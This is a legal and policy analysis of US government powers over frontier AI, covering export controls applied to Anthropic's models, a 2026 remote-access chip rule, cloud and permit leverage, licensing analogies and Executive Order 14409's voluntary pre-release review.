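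By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which by its account blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless requests more often. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Lutnick's last letter may not have made these promises legally binding, but Anthropic has strong reasons to keep them after losing its best products for 18 days.

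### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The government's position needs three premises.

1. The EAR cover the models.
2. Anthropic exports a model whenever a foreign person uses it over the internet.
3. The provisions that Lutnick cited allow a licence requirement for every such export, to anyone in the world.

The first premise is easy to defend for weights, because they contain the information needed to run the model. Lutnick named the models themselves, which Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never done before. To count as technology, information must be for developing, producing or using another item that the rules cover, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

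The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software, since many people could use Fable 5. This argument would probably fail if the item is the weights, because Anthropic never published them. It has a better chance if the item is access to the service, which anyone could buy. It would be little help with Mythos 5, which the public could not use.

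The second premise is the main point of dispute, and it depends on what the government thinks has crossed the border.

| Item under control | When an export happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy goes abroad, or foreign staff open the files | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | The model gives a foreign person information needed for a controlled item | Most answers contain nothing of the kind |
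| Any access | A foreign person sends a prompt and receives a reply | BIS has long treated cloud software as a service |

Lutnick's order makes sense only if access itself is an export, but someone who uses Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not go that far. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and the House is only one chamber of Congress.

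The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers carry over the model's abilities, access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but section 734.13 expressly excludes object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that a single prompt should likewise not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

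This comparison is persuasive when applied to foreigners inside the United States, but less useful for users abroad. The exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code out of the country is still an export. For users abroad, the better objection is that the model stays on its American server. Distillation might justify controls on suspicious customers who send millions of queries, but it is a poor reason to block ordinary foreign users who send only a few.

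Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has suggested treating the model's answers as the export, so that nobody needs to decide whether the model itself was released. Suppose the EAR control a piece of software for cyberattacks. Information necessary to develop that software then counts as technology. If Fable 5 gives that information to a foreign person, the answer is technology and the person has plainly received it.

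This is the strongest legal theory available to the government, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. The theory covers only answers that help with a controlled item, which a contract summary does not. To justify restricting all access, as Rozenshtein acknowledges, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate those answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about that. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick mentioned neither particular answers nor the controlled items they might help with, and that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential access.

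The third premise also has problems, because section 744.22(b) concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including British safety testers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for a finding about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The ECRA provision appears broader, but two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

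Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments do not have to approve "is informed" letters (S&P Global, 2026). That may be correct for section 744.22(b), but it doesn't settle what ECRA requires for an interim control. Emergency economic powers would also have been hard to use instead. Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and they include no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter to a single company.

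No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Some of its developers, Canadians working from Canada, could no longer use Fable 5. Legion argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and asked the judge to set it aside. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) noted on 31 July.

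If the case had continued, Legion would also have had to overcome ECRA's limits on judicial review. The act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers, not just that it acted unreasonably. But whether a prompt and a reply count as an export is a question about those powers. Legion probably had the stronger argument on the worldwide ban, though a judge might well have upheld an order that covered only weights, or only users with links to the listed countries.

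The government has kept export controls as an option. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" that it can use if they do not share models before release under the voluntary framework set up in June. In October, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line.

### Whether export law could reach training

The order of 12 June applied to finished models, but it also cut off access for Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar order could cut off their access to a model that the company is still training.

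The legal case would be stronger for engineers than for customers. An engineer who opens a checkpoint has the weights themselves, and one who edits the training program is reading source code, which section 734.13 expressly covers. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay treat access to weights as the clearest example of something export law can control. BIS would still need a legal basis for requiring a licence. It could add an entry to the control list, and Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category for items BIS has not yet classified. It could also send another "is informed" letter if it could show a risk of diversion to military intelligence in one of the listed countries. That finding might be believable for a Chinese citizen with access to the weights but would be hard to defend for a Canadian.

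A letter takes effect within hours, so timing would not be a problem. Compliance would be easier than in June, because a company can check the nationality of its staff far more easily than that of millions of users. The company might therefore not have to stop the run, since it could move its foreign engineers to other work and continue with citizens and permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might remove the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

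It would be more useful to grant the licence with conditions. BIS could let foreign staff keep working on the training run if the developer protected its checkpoints, logged who opened them and gave officials a security plan. These conditions are closely related to the risk that technology will leak abroad. A requirement to test the model for biological weapons knowledge is less related to that risk, and a limit on the size of the run is even less so. A developer might accept all of these conditions to keep its staff, but if it refused the last two, BIS would have a weak case for requiring them.

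The government loses this leverage when a project is purely domestic. If only US citizens and permanent residents work on the training run and the weights never leave the company's American data centres, nothing is sent abroad or released to a foreign person, so there is no export to license. This is true however large the run is, and even if the model is found to be dangerous. The company's plan to sell the model worldwide doesn't count as an export either. BIS could prepare an order for the day the model is released, and a developer that expected one might agree to tests during training. That would give the government some influence over the run, but no power to inspect or stop it.

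The rule on US persons is the only part of the EAR that might fill the gap, because it does not require an item to cross a border. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires US persons to have a licence to "support" the development or production of biological or chemical weapons anywhere in the world, among other listed activities. Support includes any service the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence because an activity "could involve" support. A government could therefore argue that training a frontier model is a service that may benefit a weapons programme, because such models can help people make biological weapons and developers know this.

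The wording is broad enough to allow this argument, but a court would probably reject it. The rule concerns assistance in making weapons, and a developer that knows of no weapons programme knows only that some future user might misuse its product. On the government's reading, a university that teaches microbiology might need a licence too. The case would be stronger against a developer that had seen its model give real help with a weapon and still planned to supply the model, without safeguards, to a customer it suspected.

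The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't simply add frontier training to the list of restricted activities. The Export Control Reform Act limits its authority over Americans' conduct to particular subjects, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and work for certain foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed to extend the rule on Americans' activities to cover support for a wider range of foreign military and intelligence users. The text in force in August 2026 did not include the change, and even the proposed version would not have covered an American company training a model for ordinary customers.

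The internal run is a better target for a BIS letter than a purely domestic company run if foreign staff work on it. The company has no outside users, so the argument about customers does not apply, and it has not published anything that would take the weights outside the EAR. A letter could restrict the engineers who handle the weights. For employees who only send prompts to the model, even in the same office, it would still be unclear whether access is a release. The greater difficulty is that BIS would have to know about the model before it could write the letter. Export law gives it no general right to be told about training, so it would need reports under section 705 of the Defense Production Act or a tip from someone inside the company.

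Export law hardly restricts the university run. The consortium intends to publish its weights, data and code, and section 734.7 excludes them from the EAR once it does. Before then, a separate exclusion for fundamental research would probably cover foreign students and staff who work on the model. The 2025 control on weights would not have applied to the model either, because the run uses far less than 10^26 FLOP.

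In the overseas run, a foreign developer trains its own model abroad, so its weights are not a US export. The Diffusion Rule would have covered some foreign-made weights trained on advanced chips made with US technology, but the rule has lapsed. American engineers who joined the project would need a licence if they knew their work might benefit, for example, Chinese military intelligence. If the customer is an ordinary company, the US items that export law most clearly covers are the chips in the data centre, and BIS can set terms for those before training begins.

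## Rules on chips, cloud computing and data centre sites

Governments can often detect the resources a training run needs even when they can't observe the run itself. A handful of companies design and make the chips, so officials can count the chips at the factory and at the border. The 100,000 chips in the company run would draw about 150 megawatts with their cooling, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes, and any electricity company would notice a customer of that size. A developer that rents its chips has to give a name and a means of payment to a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its computers over the internet.

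A developer's chips, cloud computing and data centre sites show how much training it could do, but very little about the model. A government can therefore use rules on these inputs to decide who may train and where. If it also wants the model to be secure or tested, it has to make that a condition of getting the chips, the cloud account or the building.

### Chip licences and the terms they carry

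BIS requires a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to many countries, especially those in its Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026, in which BIS confirmed that exporters also need a licence to supply these chips to any subsidiary of a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the subsidiary operates, including a Chinese company's office in Ireland.

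In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the agency would refuse export licences for certain chips to China with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau are capped at 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely. These conditions cover the supply of chips and the identity of their users, but don't require a permitted user to show anyone the models it trains.

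The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has gone further on data centre security. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres apply in advance for approval to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. For data centres approved under the later AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* listed requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, a US government standard for sensitive cloud services. Such requirements would help protect a model's checkpoints during training, but BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

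BIS could probably also use licence conditions to make a foreign data centre report training runs above a certain size, or admit testers before a run ends. Nobody has a right to an export licence, and courts have little power under ECRA to review a refusal. BIS would need a reason connected with national security or foreign policy, but a model's ability to help with cyberattacks is such a reason wherever the developer trains it. The US government could therefore ask more of a data centre in Malaysia than of one in Texas.

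Enforcement is the weak point. BIS has the most influence before the chips are shipped. Afterwards it depends on inspections abroad and the threat to refuse the next shipment. Smugglers ignore the terms. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the power use assumed above, that is about a million chips. The estimate is rough because the trade is hidden, but a tenth of that number would be enough for the company run.

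### Emergency powers and the customers of cloud providers

In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that the Export Administration Regulations did not cover the sale of computing power over the internet, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy.

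The government first tried to deal with this through the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It applies once the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, if the property or the person dealing in it is under US jurisdiction. The president may also demand records of those transactions. An American company's sale of computing time to a foreign developer fits this wording fairly easily.

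Congress barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The Act's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. A developer could argue that model weights also qualify because they are a file of information, so IEEPA is a risky basis for controlling the export of a finished model.

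The exception is less of a problem during training. Under the Treasury's sanctions regulations, it does not cover materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, such as a model still in training. A court might reject the Treasury's reading, but renting out chips is a service, and a rule that only requires providers to identify their customers does not stop information from crossing a border.

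President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule in January 2021, under an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report training, and in January 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that covered both. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. If a provider learned of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks, it would have had to tell Commerce within 15 days. The provisional threshold was again 10^26 operations, but the training also had to take place in a single data centre with a fast network.

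A fifteen-day reporting deadline is soon enough for some training runs but too late for others. If a foreign customer used 100,000 rented chips for a run the size of the company run, it would have more than five months of training left when the report was due. On a site as large as Colossus 2, the same run would finish before the deadline.

President Trump revoked Biden's order before Commerce finalized the regulation, which left only the 2021 order on identity checks in place. Commerce does not appear to have revived the proposal since. In June 2026, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes as a way for providers to report suspected misuse voluntarily. The bill is some evidence that providers had no existing duty to report.

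A stronger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, has gone further in Congress. It would amend ECRA so that BIS could control remote access to an item as well as its export. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS could do this if the use of the item might pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. Policy Soup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists no later action, and the bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

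Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who has proclaimed a war, a threat of war or another national emergency shut down stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Read literally, it might cover the computers in a data centre, but *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks it among the less promising powers. A president could use it to stop a training run, but it would be of little use for supervising one.

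### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS announced an interim final rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on ECRA to skip the usual notice and public comment. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime.

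The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips to data centres with certain customers. A supplier needs the licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau. This applies wherever the data centre is. Under the EAR, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, and it will decide licence applications case by case.

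Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is BIS's measure of a chip's speed: the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value the chip works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so the threshold comes to roughly 760 of these chips:

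989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At the utilisation assumed earlier, 760 chips would take about eight months to complete the university run and more than sixty years to complete the company run. Any covered company that rents enough chips in one place for frontier training will be far above the threshold, as will many customers with smaller plans. A customer could try to stay below it by renting from several data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together if they share work and data as a unified whole, but separate providers may not know about each other.

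BIS says in its summary that the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from these countries to train advanced models on US chips. But the licence requirement depends on the amount of computing power, so it applies equally to a customer that only runs finished models. The exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A data centre that relies on this exception has to know something about what its customer is computing, which is more than most export rules require.

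A second provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent can receive chips there without a licence if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its entry for model weights.

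The rule is on fairly firm legal ground because BIS put the licence requirement on the chips, according to their use, rather than declaring that renting a chip is an export. It has long done the same for goods that might end up in missiles. The requirement also covers many chips already abroad. A change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence even though the chips do not move.

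Data centres that already had such customers are a harder case, because the use of their chips hasn't changed. BIS gives them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. BIS can probably refuse to license new chips for a data centre that doesn't comply, but it would have more trouble punishing a company for services that needed no licence under its earlier advice.

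### The overseas run

Whether US law covers a foreign developer's overseas training run depends mostly on where the developer has its headquarters, but also on the country where it rents the chips.

| Developer | Data centre | Licence needed for the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Malaysia | Yes, because of both the customer and the country |
| Chinese | Norway | Yes, because of the customer, if it rents more than the threshold |
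| French | Malaysia | Yes, because of the country, unless the chips go to a US-headquartered company |
| French | Norway | No |

In the first two cases, BIS could stop the run before it begins, or set terms for it. The supplier needs a licence before it delivers the chips or, if they are already in place, the data centre's owner needs one before giving the developer large-scale access. In the third case, the licence covers a delivery that may take place years before the French developer rents the chips, so BIS could influence the run only by putting lasting conditions in that licence.

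BIS's capacity to enforce the rule is less certain. A data centre operator knows how many chips a customer is renting, but a Chinese developer can rent through a company whose owners are hard to trace, and BIS depends on foreign operators to investigate. These operators seem to be taking the rule seriously. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train at home and use foreign data centres only to run their models, which would make the US government even less likely to learn about the training.

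A court would probably uphold the rule for new chips and new customers. Morrison Foerster explain that it also covers US chips inside foreign-made servers, so an operator can't avoid it by buying complete servers from a foreign manufacturer. Chinese developers therefore already need a US licence for training, although officials grant it based on the developer's nationality and the likely use of the chips. A French developer in Norway could train an equally dangerous model without US permission.

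The rule also appears not to cover a Chinese developer that rents chips inside the United States, because nobody exports a chip or transfers one within a foreign country. The AI Diffusion Rule partly addressed this gap. Under that rule, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud provider was in some cases supposed to ask whether its customer meant to export the model, and to apply for a licence if necessary. BIS has now removed the control on model weights that made the question useful. The 2024 proposal on foreign customers would have covered such a developer's training run, and the Remote Access Security Act might cover it.

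### Why the company run escapes customer checks

None of these rules covers the company run or the internal run. No chips go abroad, and because the developer uses its own data centres, no cloud provider could check or report it. Renting the chips from another American company would change little, because the 2024 proposal required checks only on foreign customers.

The government could look for a foreign interest that would let it use IEEPA. Foreign funds own shares in some American AI developers, and the Act covers property in which a foreign national has "any interest". But shareholders do not directly own a company's computers. If owning shares counted as an interest in the company's property, a president who had declared a suitable emergency could regulate the property of almost any large American business. A judge would probably reject that reading, even without considering other limits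 on emergency powers. BIS would do better to ask the developer about the training run under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

### Land, electricity and air permits

The company needs permission to build its data centre. Officials grant this permission about two years before the first training run, so they can't yet judge any model, but they can set terms that apply to every model the company later trains there.

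The federal government has tried once to oversee frontier AI through leases of its own land. On 14 January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites for frontier AI data centres. The order required developers to accept security standards that covered model weights and to evaluate the national security implications of models developed on the sites. President Trump revoked it in July 2025, before anyone had built a data centre under it. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, still offers federal land and speeds up environmental reviews, but does not require developers to secure or test models.

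A government that leases public land for a data centre can bargain over terms it could not impose as a regulator, so lease conditions would be fairly safe in court. They could cover every training run in the building, including runs whose models the developer doesn't sell. But a developer that dislikes the terms can avoid them by building on private land.

Almost every large data centre needs a grid connection, which makes electricity a more tempting source of leverage. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, told regional grid operators to fix their rules on data centres. FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). FERC member David LaCerte warned that the commission would dictate the solutions if the operators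 failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). Politicians are mainly worried about who pays. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) describes efforts by the White House and Congress to stop data centres from shifting grid costs to other customers.

FERC could not easily add a test for dangerous abilities. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether a legal duty to serve the public interest allowed FERC's predecessor to ban job discrimination by electricity companies. The Court held that "public interest" in this law meant a plentiful supply of energy at reasonable prices, so the agency could consider discrimination only where it affected matters such as rates. A condition on a data centre's power use during a shortage would meet that standard, but a condition on its models'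 knowledge of biology almost certainly would not.

Air permits have the same problem. A developer that installs gas turbines to power its chips generally needs a permit under the Clean Air Act, often from a state or local agency, which can limit the turbines' emissions and require better equipment. The Act gives the agency no power to examine a model, and few of its staff would know how. The agency can delay a project, though, and a developer with billions of dollars of idle chips might offer safety commitments to get a faster decision. But an agency that openly traded permits for such promises would invite a lawsuit, and the developer could look for a more welcoming county. *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) describes permitting as more fractured than ever, so the developer would have varied options.

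## Approval before development or release

Permits for land, power and emissions give officials some influence over the building where a developer trains a model, but not over the model itself. A licensing regime for frontier AI would require the developer to get official approval for the model before training or releasing it. No US statute creates such a regime, but in June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary review that critics say amounts to licensing, and members of Congress have proposed compulsory rules.

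### What a licence is and when companies need one

A licensing regime bans an activity until the applicant convinces an authority to allow it. The applicant submits evidence, and a standard of proof sets how convincing that evidence must be. The authority can inspect the applicant's work and revoke the licence if something goes wrong. The ban matters most because the activity can't go ahead while the authority has doubts, which gives the applicant a strong reason to produce good evidence.

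*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests three American regulators as models for regulating AI: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Companies need permission from these agencies at different stages of a product's development.

| Product | No permission needed | Permission based on plans or early evidence | Permission based on the finished product |
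|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Designing it | Building it | Loading fuel and operating it |
| Drug | Making the compound and testing it on animals | Giving it to people in a trial | Selling it |
| Aircraft | Designing and building a prototype | Flying the prototype | Building and selling copies |

The NRC grants a construction permit and an operating licence if it finds reasonable assurance that the reactor will not endanger public health and safety. At the construction stage, the applicant may leave some safety questions open if it describes the research that will answer them. (Companies can also apply for a combined licence, but the plant must still pass inspections before they load fuel.)

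A drug company must send the FDA its animal results and trial plan before it tests a drug on people. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency orders it to hold off. To sell the drug, however, it needs the FDA's approval, which requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug works. The FAA issues a type certificate approving an aircraft's design once the maker has shown that the design meets detailed technical standards. The agency can write such standards because engineers have spent decades studying why aircraft crash, but nobody has comparable data on frontier models.

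Pre-training is most like building a reactor, because it takes a large site and a great deal of money and largely determines the final product. But engineers can calculate from the drawings how a reactor will behave, while a developer who can forecast a model's loss still doesn't know which dangerous abilities the model will have. The danger at this stage is closer to that of making a new compound in a laboratory. The risk grows when people start to run the model and give it tools, as they do during reinforcement learning and internal use, so those stages resemble a first human trial or a test flight.

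The FDA lets companies invent and make drugs without its permission, although Mark and Scher present it as a model for controlling development. Only the nuclear example supports requiring a licence before pre-training. The drug and aviation examples support requiring permission before a company uses a new AI model, even internally.

### Whether a hazard statute could supply the ban

An agency can't create a licensing regime without a statute that bans unlicensed activity. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would need to pass a new statute for AI. The most plausible alternatives are existing laws on nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, since a frontier model might help someone create any of these.

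The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires licences for reactors and nuclear materials. A data centre that trains models contains neither, but the Act also has secrecy rules for "restricted data", which covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on making nuclear material or using it to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The government has long held that such data are secret from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen worked them out without seeing official documents. If a model could generate instructions for building a warhead, its weights would arguably contain restricted data, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the developer from sharing the weights.

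The Atomic Energy Act would cover almost no training runs. A model that plans cyberattacks or designs viruses may be very dangerous without containing any data on atomic weapons. Even for nuclear knowledge, the Act is hard to apply before training, because it mainly restricts sharing the data, and officials would have to test a trained model to learn whether it had any.

Mark and Scher therefore treat the Act as a precedent for a new law that would classify AI research. Their historical example is Leo Szilard and other physicists, who began withholding papers in 1940. One of these papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists, who had measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. The example suggests that secrecy can slow a rival, but because the physicists agreed to withhold their own papers, it is weak evidence on whether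 a government could impose secrecy on competing companies.

The Federal Select Agent Program is a complete licensing regime, but it does not cover AI models. Laboratories must register with the health or agriculture department before they possess, use or transfer any of several dozen dangerous germs and toxins. The FBI screens their staff, inspectors visit, and the departments can suspend or revoke a registration. Some experiments need separate approval in advance. The programme regulates physical agents, toxins and some genetic material, not model weights. A developer that grew anthrax to check its model's advice would need a registered laboratory, but the registration would cover only the anthrax. The departments could not add a computer program to the list, because the statute lets them list only biological agents and toxins.

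The biological and chemical weapons statutes make it a crime to develop, acquire or possess such weapons, and in some circumstances to help others do so. They don't provide for licensing AI training, but the government can seek an injunction against preparations for the crime, so it would not always have to wait for an attack. The statutes don't cover training a general-purpose model that a stranger might misuse, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew it was helping with a weapon. The Supreme Court has also been unwilling to stretch these laws, and in *Bond v. United States* (2014) it refused to apply the chemical weapons statute to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door and car. Prosecutors would need no new legal theory to charge a developer that knowingly trained a model for a weapons programme.

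### Executive Order 14409

President Trump rejected a draft order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 and signed a much narrower version on 2 June, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The signed version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending computer networks, but section 3 deals with AI models.

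Under Section 3(a), the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments must develop a classified benchmark to test models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Unlike a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, this approach could identify a dangerous model trained with less compute. But a model that was excellent at biology and poor at hacking would not qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray also points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the secret criteria, and that the public gets no opportunity to comment on those criteria.

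Section 3(b) asks the departments to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model "under development" is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and could help choose those partners. The public might wait longer, because the 30 days come before this limited release.

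Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. A White House official therefore overstated the clause when later describing it as a bar on compulsory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce's export directive to Anthropic was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the clause but did not violate its text.

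The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that attackers might target the sensitive model details that would accumulate in federal systems. The order provided no new money and left open who would do much of the technical work.

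### The release of GPT-5.6 and the August framework

The US government began reviewing model releases before it had a framework for doing so. In late June, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

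OpenAI agreed. It began the preview on 26 June with about 20 partners, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request but did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". It argued that the delay kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, but said it had accepted the arrangement as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

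The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI scheduled the general launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The White House denied giving any clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

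The administration finished the framework at the beginning of August and decided not to publish it. Most public information about it comes from people who attended White House briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed-source frontier models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During a review of up to 30 days involving officials from several agencies, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access, and log who used it.

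Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that even the companies that saw the final text couldn't photograph or scan it, so they have had to rely on memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers they would know one when they made it. By September, companies still had questions about whom to contact and who would review their models.

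Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, asks a federal court to order the release of the AI testing framework, the participants' names and the legal authority claimed for it. The non-profit, which works against authoritarianism, says the government has named no statute as the basis for the review. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

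### Whether the review is licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. On this view, no single step amounts to a licence, but the export directive to Anthropic adds an implied threat to every later request. Its author, Adam Conner, used the same description in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

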